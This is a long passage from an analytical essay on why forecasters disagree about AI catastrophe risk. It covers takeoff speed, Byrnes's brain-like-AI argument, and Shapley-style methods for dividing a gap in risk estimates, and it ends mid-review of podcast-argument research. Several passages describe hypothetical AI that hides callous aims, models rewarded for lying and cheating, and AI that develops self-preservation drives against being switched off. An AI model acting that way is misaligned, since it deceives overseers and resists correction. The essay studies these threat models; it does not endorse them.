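A writer on AI governance sorted possible futures along two axes, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. A commenter objected that the axes weren't independent. The commenter argued that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must think progress is fast, and that fast progress implies a fast takeoff.

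The writer, who measured takeoff from near-human systems to a sudden jump in ability, answered with two counterexamples. AI might reach human level quickly, free people from most work, and then stall until somebody found a new approach, which could take off at any speed. Or the cost of bigger systems might make progress very slow until the first AGI, which could then improve itself almost at once or very slowly. Both scenarios are possible, so speed before human level doesn't determine speed after it. The two could still be correlated, and the writer agreed that they go together in many scenarios.

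The commenter then separated two meanings of "hard". How hard it will be *in practice* to align AI depends on how much time there is. How hard the problem is in itself seems like a separate question, but the commenter thought that views on it also go with views on speed, because pessimists like Yudkowsky rely on a discontinuity to argue both that takeoff will be fast and that alignment is hard. The commenter allowed one exception, that someone who expects a discontinuity could be hopeful about alignment if earlier AI could do enough of the research. The writer wasn't sure about that case but offered another, that slow-moving governance is compatible with a sudden jump if the jump is far enough away. For example, a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate can still be in force before a week-long takeoff.

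The writer also said that Yudkowsky's pessimism about governance was mostly unrelated to his pessimism about alignment. If so, much of his pessimism about governance would remain even if he learned that alignment was easy.

The writer and the commenter were both right, because they meant different things by independence. The writer meant that every combination of speed and difficulty is possible, which is enough for planning. The commenter was talking about which combinations are likely. To attribute disagreement to takeoff speed, we need to know which combinations are likely and why.

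### Byrnes and the kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, holds most of the pessimistic beliefs and derives them from a single premise. In *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2* (both 2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a yet-undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the one in the human brain. He expects that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent. He thinks more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

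Fast takeoff follows from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model starts by imitating what people have written, which makes it useful early. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go without studying human games. It would be unimpressive for a long time, and by the time people took notice, its makers would have removed almost every obstacle to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that the remaining research would take between nothing and 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* envisions millions. He thinks the work might take two years at most, and possibly less than a week. Training might need no more than a single gaming graphics card. His takeoff doesn't require AI to improve itself. It starts when the new AI still seems irrelevant, well below human level, so the part above human level would be even shorter.

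The lack of imitation also makes alignment hard. When a language model trains on text, Byrnes points out, seeing that the next letter is "a" turns directly into writing "a". A model that has read about a lot of decent behaviour will therefore mostly behave decently, and its competence comes from the same imitation. He illustrates the effect on competence with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitation raises that to 0.1 percent, and later training by reward raises it to 30 percent. Imitation thus accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises.

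A brain-like AI wouldn't learn decent behaviour by watching people. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but it wouldn't start wanting to fit in or caring about the man. Its aims would come from the reward its programmers wrote, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would make it kind. He expects that without such a reward, the AI would be callous and hide it.

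The other three beliefs follow as well. This kind of AI is an agent by design, because it makes plans and chooses the ones that reward training has taught it to value. Once it could contribute to alignment research at all, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. Tens of thousands of groups or individuals could train one, so governments would gain little by monitoring a few giant data centres.

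If Byrnes learned that takeoff will be slow, he would mainly conclude that he was wrong about which kind of AI is coming. His estimate of the risk would presumably fall a long way, mostly because he expected a different kind of AI and only partly because of the speed. He considers one case in which only the speed changes. A single group with a long lead and a secret algorithm could choose to go slowly, which he thinks might stretch the takeoff by months. The group would have more time for testing, but the AI would still be the callous kind.

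Byrnes was long perplexed that so many researchers put the chance of doom at 50 percent or less. Then he imagined that Claude just keeps getting smarter, that its quirks get fixed, and that anyone can make it care about people by telling it to. Much of what those researchers write started to make sense to him. He also realized that he had been assuming alignment is hard in some of his own arguments about defending the world from AI. One person's introspection isn't strong evidence, but it is the right sort, because the low estimates stopped seeming strange to him when he changed his assumptions about the kind of AI and how easy it is to align.

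Someone could expect a completely new kind of AI, as Byrnes does, without expecting as fast a takeoff. In the first long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argued that even this kind of AI would probably take off more slowly than Byrnes expects. Somebody would build a worse version first, perhaps combined with language models, and run it on an enormous number of chips. The commenter expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimated that even in Go, strongly superhuman play probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing as skilled human play. The commenter also thought brain-like AI less likely than Byrnes does, but said that this explained only part of their disagreement.

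Alignment could also be hard even if no new kind of AI appears. Byrnes warns that companies increasingly train language models on results, which rewards lying and cheating when these succeed, so the reasons to trust the models are getting weaker. Although he and Yudkowsky both expect a fast takeoff, Byrnes is more hopeful about alignment because he expects programmers to be able to choose an AI's drives, whereas evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, through drives such as hunger.

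### Four reasons two beliefs go together

Suppose a moderate thinks the risk of catastrophe depends on whether AI does enough alignment research in time. The risk is 20 percent if it does and 80 percent if it doesn't. The moderate expects a slow takeoff and thinks AI is 90 percent likely to do enough research in time, so their overall estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 percent. If they then become convinced that takeoff will be fast, how much their estimate should rise depends on how takeoff speed is connected to whether AI does the research in time.

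A belief about takeoff speed may imply a belief about whether AI can help with research. If takeoff lasts a weekend and AI is no use for research before it starts, the help can't come in time. The estimate then rises to 80 percent, and speed explains all 54 points of the increase, even though it affects the estimate only through the belief about research. But a slower takeoff doesn't imply that AI's research will be useful. A pessimist who stops expecting a weekend takeoff can still think that research will be worthless, in which case speed explains nothing.

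Or one belief may be evidence for the other. Suppose a fast takeoff is a sign, though not proof, that alignment research is hard to automate, and learning that takeoff will be fast lowers the chance of help from 90 percent to 50. The moderate's estimate rises to 50 percent, so speed accounts for 24 points. Those points measure the effect of *learning* how fast takeoff will be, which can differ from the effect of changing it. For example, a law that slowed takeoff wouldn't necessarily make alignment research easier to automate.

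If fast takeoff and higher risk have a common cause, it matters why takeoff is fast. Suppose brain-like AI would both speed up takeoff and cut the chance of help to 10 percent, while speed by itself makes no difference. If the moderate learns that takeoff will be fast because AI will be brain-like, their estimate should rise to 74 percent. If they learn that it will be fast because governments are spending heavily on language models, their estimate should stay at 26 percent. The kind of AI accounts for the 48-point difference, but researchers who surveyed people only about speed would attribute it to speed. They could avoid this mistake by telling people which kind of AI to assume and then asking about fast and slow takeoffs.

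A habit of thought can also shape both someone's view of takeoff and their other beliefs about AI risk. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* suggests several such habits, including whether people trust a chain of reasoning that no experiment has confirmed, and whether they prefer to forecast from broadly similar past cases. The author had read about these debates for years, partly for a doctorate, but calls the list a set of impressions. For example, someone who distrusts long arguments may doubt both that takeoff will be sudden and that a well-behaved AI could be plotting. If an experiment changed their mind about takeoff, they would still distrust long arguments and would probably still have the second doubt.

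Finally, people may pick up both beliefs from the same social circle, without either being a reason for the other. In 2019 Cottier and Shah noted that support for discontinuity in the AI safety community seemed to have fallen a good deal within a few years, and that the writing of Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, was a key influence. They couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had joined. Newcomers who got their view of takeoff from Christiano may well have adopted his views on other things too.

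The comments under Christiano's list show how hard this is to detect. One reader had privately written down their disagreements with Yudkowsky and found that many of them matched Christiano's, including those about takeoff and generalization. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. The reader hadn't copied the points from Christiano, so the overlap suggests that the two had similar reasons, or at least had read the same things earlier. Without the private list, an outsider would have seen only one more person agreeing with Christiano.

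If the link is purely social, a moderate who changes their mind about speed has no reason to change it about anything else. In the example, their estimate stays at 26 percent, so speed explains none of the disagreement. But if they took both beliefs on trust from their friends, like the doctor with the teacher, that trust is a common cause of both. Learning that their friends were wrong about takeoff then gives them a reason to doubt what those friends say about research. The same two beliefs can be linked in several of these ways at once, even in one person.

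### Lists of cruxes and maps of them

The simplest way to record disagreements is to list them. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* asks people for propositions that they think are 5 to 95 percent likely to be true and that would shift their estimate of existential risk by at least 5 percent. Its six examples include takeoff speed, the year AGI arrives, and whether the world could agree to pause.

The effects of the items on these lists can't simply be added together. One respondent gave six claims with a probability for each. One claim was that training will continue to depend on dense, detailed feedback. Another, "partially downstream" of the first, was that the strongest models will remain easy to correct. The respondent's probability of doom would go up a lot if either claim proved false. But if the first were false, the second would be more likely to be false too, so adding the two increases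 would count some of the same danger twice. Adding can also understate the combined effect. If another of the respondent's claims were false, they would expect strong AI a few years later, but if a further claim were false as well, the delay could be more than ten years.

Under the 5 percent rule, a pessimist who is 98 percent sure that takeoff will be fast can't list takeoff speed as a crux, however much depends on it, and neither can a moderate who is 98 percent sure that it will be slow. Speed could therefore explain most of their disagreement without appearing on either list.

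Cottier and Shah drew a diagram with arrows between their hypotheses. In it, a discontinuity leaves less opportunity to correct course, which weakens any plan that relies on experiment. A reader who doesn't expect a discontinuity can still see a danger in the separate box for "creeping failure", in which small problems build up while people become too dependent on AI to back out. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows stand for evidence or soft relations, not strict implications. A missing arrow doesn't mean that two beliefs are unrelated. When a reader suggested an extra one, the reply was that the connection was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Another reader noticed that the diagram covered only technical questions and left out, for instance, whether AI researchers will be careful without anyone making them, so it can't show how beliefs about institutions connect with beliefs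 about takeoff speed.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a model that builds on this diagram and can take probability estimates. The model includes common causes in a module of general assumptions about intelligence, such as how hard intelligence is to improve around the human level, whether improvement gets steeply harder after that, and whether there is a ceiling not far above. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, those assumptions feed into the chance of a discontinuity, the chance of an intelligence explosion, and takeoff speed, which the MTAIR team defines as how fast the economy grows once human-level AI has matured. In the team's summary of well-known people's views, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they differ on whether there will be a sudden jump *without* self-improvement and on whether many comparably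 powerful systems will share the world or only a few will dominate it.

The part of the model that deals with failure includes two routes to safe AI. People can correct problems as they appear, which gets harder the faster AI improves, or they can align AI before it reaches human level, in which case later speed matters much less. Takeoff speed should therefore matter a great deal to someone who relies on the first route, and less to someone who relies on the second. As a result, two people can agree about every connection in the model and still attribute different amounts of risk to takeoff speed.

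The MTAIR arrows stand for probabilistic influence, so they don't distinguish evidence from causes. For example, the team treats short timelines as a sign that few breakthroughs remain, and tells readers not to worry if that seems backwards. This becomes a problem when a user sets takeoff to "slow" to see how far the risk falls. The user has to decide whether the assumptions about intelligence should change to match. If they do, the result includes everything those assumptions affect, rather than only the effect of speed itself. The maps also don't show who learned what from whom.

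A shared map also assumes that people agree on which arrows to draw and disagree only about the probabilities. Byrnes and Christiano disagree about the arrows. Byrnes draws a strong arrow from the kind of AI to nearly everything else, while several of Christiano's objections to Yudkowsky are that one claim doesn't follow from another. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents software that extracts a probabilistic model from ordinary prose. If the software works well enough, researchers could draw a separate map for each writer and compare the arrows before filling in the probabilities.

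## Dividing the gap in risk estimates among several premises

Once two people have each estimated the probability of a fast takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is fast and if it is slow, dividing the gap between their risk estimates among these premises is mostly arithmetic. Demographers and economists have long used the same arithmetic to explain why two groups have different death rates or wages. The shares always add up to 100 percent, but they depend on choices that the two people's estimates don't determine, and these choices can make the same premise look minor or dominant.

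### Speed and what follows from it

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining the difference between two rates. One town might have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old, or because its people are more likely to die at any given age. Kitagawa's method assigns each explanation a share of the difference. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published similar methods for wage gaps in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the economists' version is more general, but that the two can match exactly when the outcome is a yes or no and the characteristics are categories. The takeoff case meets these conditions if we classify every takeoff as either fast or slow. The probability of a fast takeoff then corresponds to the town's age mix, and the risk of catastrophe at each speed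 corresponds to the death rate at each age.

This example uses an invented pessimist and moderate, so their numbers and the shares calculated from them are only illustrative. The pessimist thinks a fast takeoff is 80 percent likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent if takeoff is fast and 85 percent if slow. The pessimist's overall estimate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93 percent. The moderate thinks a fast takeoff is 30 percent likely, and puts the risk at 60 percent if takeoff is fast and 20 percent if slow, a threefold difference like the one Shlegeris reported. The moderate's overall estimate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 percent, so the gap is 61 percentage points.

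Combining each person's view of how likely a fast takeoff is with each person's view of what speed implies gives four estimates (all illustrative):

| | Moderate's risks at each speed | Pessimist's risks at each speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate's chance of a fast takeoff (30%) | 32% | 88% |
| Pessimist's chance of a fast takeoff (80%) | 52% | 93% |

If the moderate adopts the pessimist's view of speed and changes nothing else, the moderate's estimate rises from 32 to 52 percent. Speed then explains 20 points of the 61-point gap, or 33 percent. If the pessimist adopts the moderate's view of speed instead, the pessimist's estimate falls only from 93 to 88 percent, and speed explains 8 percent of the gap.

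To see why, let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, F the risk if takeoff is fast and S the risk if it is slow. The overall risk is pF + (1 − p)S, or S + p(F − S). Changing p by 0.5 therefore changes the overall risk by half of F − S, the extra risk from a fast takeoff. The moderate thinks a fast takeoff adds 40 points of risk, so the change is 20 points. The pessimist thinks it adds 10, so the change is 5. Speed explains little of the gap when measured with the pessimist's estimates because the pessimist expects a catastrophe either way.

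The method attributes the rest of the gap to different beliefs about what speed implies, but this part can also include other disagreements. These two would be 65 points apart if takeoff were certain to be slow, and any disagreement about generalization or institutions that contributes to those 65 points is counted here. Researchers who use the method on survey data have the same problem. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the corresponding part of its results also includes the effects of unobserved factors.

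The two possible answers for speed differ because the two changes overlap. Changing only the moderate's view of speed adds 20 points, and changing only the moderate's view of what speed implies adds 56. The sum is 76, which is 15 more than the actual gap of 61. This 15-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that the original Oaxaca-Blinder method assigns the whole interaction to one factor or the other. Speed explains 5 points if we subtract the 15 from its share, and 20 if we subtract them from the other share. Kitagawa's formula uses averages of the two groups, which in effect splits the interaction in half, so speed explains 12.5 points, or about 20 percent of the gap. Another version of Kitagawa's formula reports the interaction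 separately.

If the pessimist and the moderate agreed on the probability p of a fast takeoff, their risk estimates would still differ by 65 − 30p points. The gap would be 41 points if they settled on the pessimist's 80 percent, and 56 points if they settled on the moderate's 30 percent. If both became certain that takeoff would be fast, the gap would shrink to 35 points. If both became certain that it would be slow, the gap would grow to 65 points, even though they no longer disagreed about speed.

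Speed's share can be negative. Suppose the pessimist puts the risk at 92 percent if takeoff is fast and 97 percent if it is slow, perhaps because a fast takeoff might leave one careful team in charge. The pessimist's overall estimate is still 93 percent, but adopting the moderate's view of speed now raises it to 95.5 percent. Speed therefore explains minus 4 percent of the illustrative gap if we start from the pessimist's estimates, though it still explains 33 percent if we start from the moderate's.

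Reversals of this kind occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive-care records to estimate how much of the difference between men's and women's death rates came from their condition on admission. In one group of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. The difference in condition accounted for 2.1 of those points under the relationship between condition and death that held for women, but for minus 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero, under the relationship that held for men. Across 139 subsets of the records, at least one part of the split changed sign in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with the most complex of the five models used. Most of these reversals weren't statistically significant, but the paper also proves that reversals can occur even with unlimited data, and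 it recommends always reporting both directions.

### Points, odds and the chance of survival

So far we have measured shares in percentage points, but we could measure the same gap in odds. A probability of 32 percent means odds of about 0.47 to 1, and 93 percent means about 13 to 1, so the pessimist's odds are 28 times the moderate's. Adopting the pessimist's view of speed multiplies the moderate's odds by 2.3. To turn such factors into shares that add up, we take their logarithms, which puts them on the log-odds scale. The logarithm of 2.3 is 25 percent of the logarithm of 28, so speed explains 25 percent of the gap. From the pessimist's side, the change between 88 and 93 percent multiplies the odds by 1.8, which makes speed's share 18 percent.

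The illustrative range has therefore narrowed from 8–33 percent to 18–25 percent, although nobody's beliefs have changed. A move from 88 to 93 percent covers only five points because there is little room left near 100, but in odds it is a considerable change, nearly as large as the move from 32 to 52 percent.

We could also measure the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe. The pessimist's view of speed cuts the moderate's chance from 68 to 48 percent, about seven tenths of its original value. From the pessimist's side, the same difference in speed cuts the chance from 12 to 7 percent, less than six tenths of its original value. On a logarithmic scale, speed explains 15 percent of the gap from the moderate's side and 24 percent from the pessimist's, whereas in points and in log-odds it explains more from the moderate's side.

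The right scale depends on the purpose. Somebody deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should usually measure the gap in percentage points, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Log-odds are better suited to questions about the strength of evidence. In the earlier example of the two doctors, trusting the scan multiplies the odds of a clot by nine whatever the doctor thinks of the blood test, so the scan has the same effect on the log-odds in either order. In a risk estimate that averages over fast and slow takeoffs, a premise doesn't multiply the odds by a fixed factor in this way, so using log-odds reduces the order dependence without removing it. Attributing "a quarter of the gap" to a premise is incomplete unless the scale is given.

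### Three premises in six orders

With more premises there are more orders in which to change them. Suppose catastrophe requires three things: a fast takeoff, alignment methods that fail to carry over to the more capable AI, and institutions that fail to stop it. A second invented pessimist gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, where each probability assumes that the earlier things have already happened. Multiplying them gives an 81 percent risk. A second invented moderate gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which makes 15 percent. The gap is about 66 points. (Here a slow takeoff carries no risk at all, so the example is even more artificial than the first.)

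The moderate now changes one belief after another until all three match the pessimist's. How much the change in speed adds depends on when it comes. These figures are illustrative too:

| Beliefs already changed | Risk before changing speed | Risk after | Speed's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 27.0% | 18% |
| Generalization | 23.8% | 42.8% | 29% |
| Institutions | 28.5% | 51.3% | 34% |
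| Both | 45.1% | 81.2% | 55% |

Speed's share of the gap depends on the order in which the moderate adopts the pessimist's beliefs, an effect called order dependence. The share triples from the top row to the bottom one, though the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in both. The moderate initially thinks a fast takeoff leads to catastrophe only 30 percent of the time, because methods and institutions both have to fail as well. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff by 40 points therefore adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 points of risk. After accepting the pessimist's other two beliefs, the moderate thinks a fast takeoff leads to catastrophe 90 percent of the time, so the same change adds 36 points.

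Speed matters more here to someone who holds the pessimist's other beliefs, whereas with the earlier pair it mattered less. The earlier pessimist saw several routes to catastrophe, so ruling out the one that requires a fast takeoff helped little. This pessimist sees a single route on which every step is necessary. Yudkowsky's position looks more like the earlier pessimist's, since he denies that his case needs a fast takeoff. A critic who treats speed as a necessary step in his argument will therefore exaggerate how much his pessimism depends on it.

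Analysts who treat each premise separately can also easily claim too much. If three analysts start from the pessimist's side and each change a different premise, they'll credit speed with 55 percent of the illustrative gap, generalization with 45 percent and institutions with 58 percent, a total of 158 percent. If they start from the moderate's side, the shares add up to only 52 percent. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) describes a candidate who lost an election by 10,000 votes after ten issues each lost her 11,000 votes. Blaming the defeat on any one issue seems reasonable only until we learn about the other nine.

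If we take logarithms of the risk, speed's share of the gap is 35 percent in every order, because adopting the pessimist's view of speed multiplies the moderate's risk by 1.8 whatever else the moderate has changed. If we instead take logarithms of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, speed's share runs from 10 percent when speed changes first to 71 percent when it changes last. The choice of scale therefore affects the answer, so an analyst needs a reason to prefer one scale other than that it removes the order dependence.

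### The Shapley average

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's output among its members when each member's contribution depends on who is already there. Each member's share is the average amount that output rises when they join, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. Here the premises are the members, and the gap in risk estimates is their output.

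Three premises have six orders. Speed comes first in two of them and last in two. In the remaining two it comes second, once after generalization and once after institutions. Its average contribution in the illustrative example is

(2 × 12 + 19 + 22.8 + 2 × 36.1) / 6 = 23 points,

which is about 35 percent of the gap. Generalization gets about 18 points and institutions about 25, and the three contributions add up to the 66 points that we set out to explain. With just two factors, as in the split Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, uses, the Shapley average is the midpoint that gave speed 20 percent for the earlier pair.

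The main argument for this average is that no other method satisfies four conditions, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, set out for economists. Applied to risk estimates, they say that:

- The contributions add up to the whole gap.
- The order of the premises makes no difference, so premises that play the same part get the same contribution.
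- A premise that never changes the estimate gets nothing.
- If we divide the outcome into parts, a premise's contributions to the parts add up to its contribution to the whole.

For example, suppose we count extinction separately from a permanent loss of control in which people survive. The condition about parts requires speed's points for extinction plus its points for loss of control to equal its points for catastrophe as a whole. Mase and colleagues use this condition but call it more debatable than the others. It makes good sense in points, because the probabilities of two outcomes that can't both happen add up, while their log-odds don't.

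In these examples, the average also changes little with the scale. Speed's average share for the three-premise pair is 34 or 35 percent in points, log-odds and both kinds of logarithm. For the earlier pair, it is between 19 and 22 percent in points, log-odds and logarithms of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The scale changes the ends of the range here much more than the average, though the averages could differ more with other numbers.

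Quintero and colleagues object that the average can hide important information, because a small positive average can come from two small positive numbers or from two large ones with opposite signs. The pessimist who thinks a slow takeoff is *more* dangerous is a mild example. Speed explains 33 percent of that gap from one side and minus 4 percent from the other, which averages to 14 percent. A reader who saw only the average would not learn that the two people disagree about whether slowing takeoff would help.

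### Combinations that nobody believes

If a pessimist and a moderate disagree about three premises, they hold only two of the eight possible combinations of beliefs. The other six are hybrids that mix the pessimist's beliefs with the moderate's, and Shapley's method requires a risk estimate for each. With ten premises there would be 1,022 hybrids. Someone could hold any of these hybrids if the premises are separable, meaning that a person can change one and keep the rest, but there may be no such person if the beliefs are correlated.

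Mase and colleagues found the same problem in methods for explaining the decisions of prediction software. Mixing the records of real people can produce a record of someone who finished high school before being born, or who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. A prediction about such a person is uninformative, and averaging it with other predictions doesn't improve it.

Hybrids in the debate about AI are rarely impossible in that sense. The moderate with three premises can coherently raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 90 percent and still give alignment methods a 60 percent chance of failing after a fast takeoff, because the 60 percent is already conditional on a fast takeoff. But something has to change the moderate's mind about speed. If it is Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will come from a new, brain-like kind of AI, the same argument is a reason to expect today's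 methods to fail, so someone who accepted it would change both numbers. The 18 percent in the table's top row describes someone who accepts the conclusion about speed but ignores what the reason for it implies about everything else, and that row carries a third of the weight in the average.

We can let the other beliefs change along with the belief about speed, but then we need to know by how much. Suppose that whatever persuades the moderate from the earlier pair to expect a fast takeoff also moves their risk estimate for each speed halfway to the pessimist's. Their estimate rises from 60 to 77.5 percent for a fast takeoff and from 20 to 52.5 percent for a slow one. Their overall estimate rises from 32 to 72.5 percent, and speed now seems to explain 66 percent of the illustrative gap, twice the larger of the two original answers. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the estimates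 move halfway, which we can't check from either person's stated probabilities.

Koh faces a similar difficulty with data on two groups of people. Switching only some of their characteristics creates mixed people, and the data on each group don't determine which characteristics would go together in the mixture. Koh therefore pairs members of the two groups so that the switching distorts them as little as possible. This rule is sensible, but it is still an added assumption.

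Another approach is to use only the beliefs people actually hold, without changing any of them. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply Shapley's average to the variation in an outcome, and value each set of inputs by how much of that variation it lets us predict. In a survey of many forecasters, we would measure how well their views on speed predict their risk estimates, then how well their views on speed and generalization together predict them, and so on. Unlike older methods for dividing variation, Owen and Prieur's never gives an input negative importance, and it still works when some combinations of inputs never occur. They illustrate it with sea turtles, which can be male or bearing eggs but never both.

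The drawback is that a belief can get credit just for being correlated with another belief. Owen and Prieur show that if an outcome depends on only one of two inputs, and the two have a correlation of ρ, the irrelevant one still gets ρ²/2 of the credit (assuming both follow a bell curve). Suppose forecasters' risk estimates depend entirely on their views about generalization. If those views had a correlation of 0.8 with their views on speed, speed would get 0.8²/2, or 32 percent, of the credit. If the correlation were perfect, speed would get half. These numbers are also illustrative, but the formula applies to any survey with the same structure. The condition that a useless premise gets no credit doesn't prevent this, because a view on speed helps to predict the risk estimate even when it has no influence on it.

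Mase and colleagues propose a related method, cohort Shapley, for explaining a single person's result. Applied to a pessimist in a survey, it would start with the average risk estimate of all respondents, then narrow the group to those who share the pessimist's view of speed, and then to those who also share the pessimist's view of generalization. Each view's contribution is the change in the average estimate when the group is narrowed by that view, averaged over the possible orders of narrowing. Every group consists of real people. But if nearly everyone who expects a fast takeoff also expects alignment methods to fail, narrowing by speed leaves few people who disagree with the pessimist about generalization, so speed can get credit for the effect of generalization. Mase and colleagues want this feature when they look for racial bias in software that doesn't use race as an input, because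 race may matter through variables correlated with it. The same feature is a drawback in a dispute about whether speed itself matters, because it doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effects of beliefs correlated with it.

An analyst can change one belief at a time, which may produce combinations of beliefs that nobody holds, or compare real people, which splits the credit among correlated beliefs. The results can differ because supposing that someone holds a belief leaves their other beliefs unchanged, whereas learning that they hold it is also evidence about their other beliefs. Averaging over the orders in which beliefs are changed doesn't remove this difference. Mase and colleagues point out that comparing the methods' results can't show which method is right, because there are no known true attributions to test them against.

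Grouping correlated premises can help with part of the problem. Audoly and colleagues recommend an extension of Shapley's method for correlated inputs. If views on speed and generalization go together in the three-premise example, we can treat them as one premise and institutions as another. The combined premise then explains about 61 percent of the illustrative gap, and institutions explain about 39 percent. The hybrids this requires are more plausible. Christiano, for example, expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does but has almost as low an opinion of institutions. The extension can also divide the 61 percent, giving speed about 34 percentage points, but only by separating the two beliefs we grouped.

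### One number or a range

A single number is fine when the question specifies who changes their mind, about what, and what happens to their other beliefs. For example, if the moderate in the earlier pair adopted only the pessimist's view of speed, the moderate's estimate would move by 20 points. Averaging that with the pessimist's 5 would make the answer less accurate. A single number is also fine when the premises hardly interact, because each premise's share is then nearly the same in every order.

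The claim that speed explains some share of *the disagreement* is different, because it leaves open whose mind changes. That share should be reported as a range, with the scale and the assumption behind each end. For the earlier pair, speed explains between 8 and 33 percent of the gap in percentage points if all other beliefs stay fixed. The low figure comes from changing the pessimist's view of speed, and the high one from changing the moderate's. The Shapley average can be added as a summary unless the two ends have opposite signs, in which case the difference in sign is the main finding.

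Both ends of such a range are exact answers to different questions, so surveying more people or asking them more carefully would not shrink it as it would a margin of error. The range also covers only the uncertainty about order. If there is reason to think the beliefs have a common cause, the report also needs a figure for what happens when they change together, such as the 66 percent in the halfway example. Someone who attributes the whole disagreement to takeoff speed could be wrong about speed alone but roughly right about speed combined with the beliefs that would change along with it.

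## Looking for clusters in surveys, reviews and transcripts

How much of a gap in risk estimates to attribute to each belief depends on which beliefs people hold together. A survey of AI experts, a set of podcast interviews and the published reviews of a report on AI risk all give some evidence of which beliefs cluster. But none of them measured takeoff speed directly, and the apparent clusters in each depend a good deal on who took part and how the researchers handled the answers.

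### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10 percent answered. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. To write the statements, Field had a language model pick out the main objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews about risk.

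Field concluded that experts hold one of two viewpoints. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wants AGI sooner and knows less of the literature on AI safety.

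Field used a low threshold for linking two beliefs. The correlation had to be statistically significant and at least 0.25, the level at which one answer accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the links are stronger. Outside this network, familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself and gain power, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more about them.

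These are correlations between statements, and Field didn't test whether the respondents fall into two groups. People spread evenly along a line from relaxed to worried would produce the same correlations as two opposed camps. More than half the respondents also agreed that some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, but this belief correlated little with their other answers and so fell largely outside both clusters.

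Safety researchers and academics nearly agreed, on average, about what AI will be like but disagreed much more about whether people could control it, although the names of the clusters suggest that experts differ mainly over whether AI will be an agent. The two groups' averages were 1.6 points apart on whether people can always turn AIs off and 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated. They were only about half a point apart on whether AIs will be tools without goals, and less than that on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge.

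Only about 9 percent of the respondents were safety researchers. Their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, so the figures probably come from just seven people. Most pessimists and moderates would be among those seven, but their answers wouldn't distinguish the two groups, because both would deny that the risks are overstated. No statement mentioned takeoff speed. The closest were that AGI is too far away to worry about and that existing methods can produce it, and neither implies anything about how fast AI will improve afterwards. The survey is therefore evidence about why some experts worry and others don't, but it can't show whether beliefs about takeoff speed explain disagreement among those who worry.

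Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles to read. None of the articles changed opinions much, which Field takes as evidence that worldviews are robust. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each article, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

### Which disagreement comes first

Surveys record what people believe, while interviews also record the reasons they give. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with AI researchers and many other people. For each conclusion a guest reached about AI risk, the models listed the premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments.

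The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and looked for where the arguments diverge. A divergence is a root if it doesn't depend on any other, and derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled its root. Without this distinction, an attribution could count the same dispute twice.

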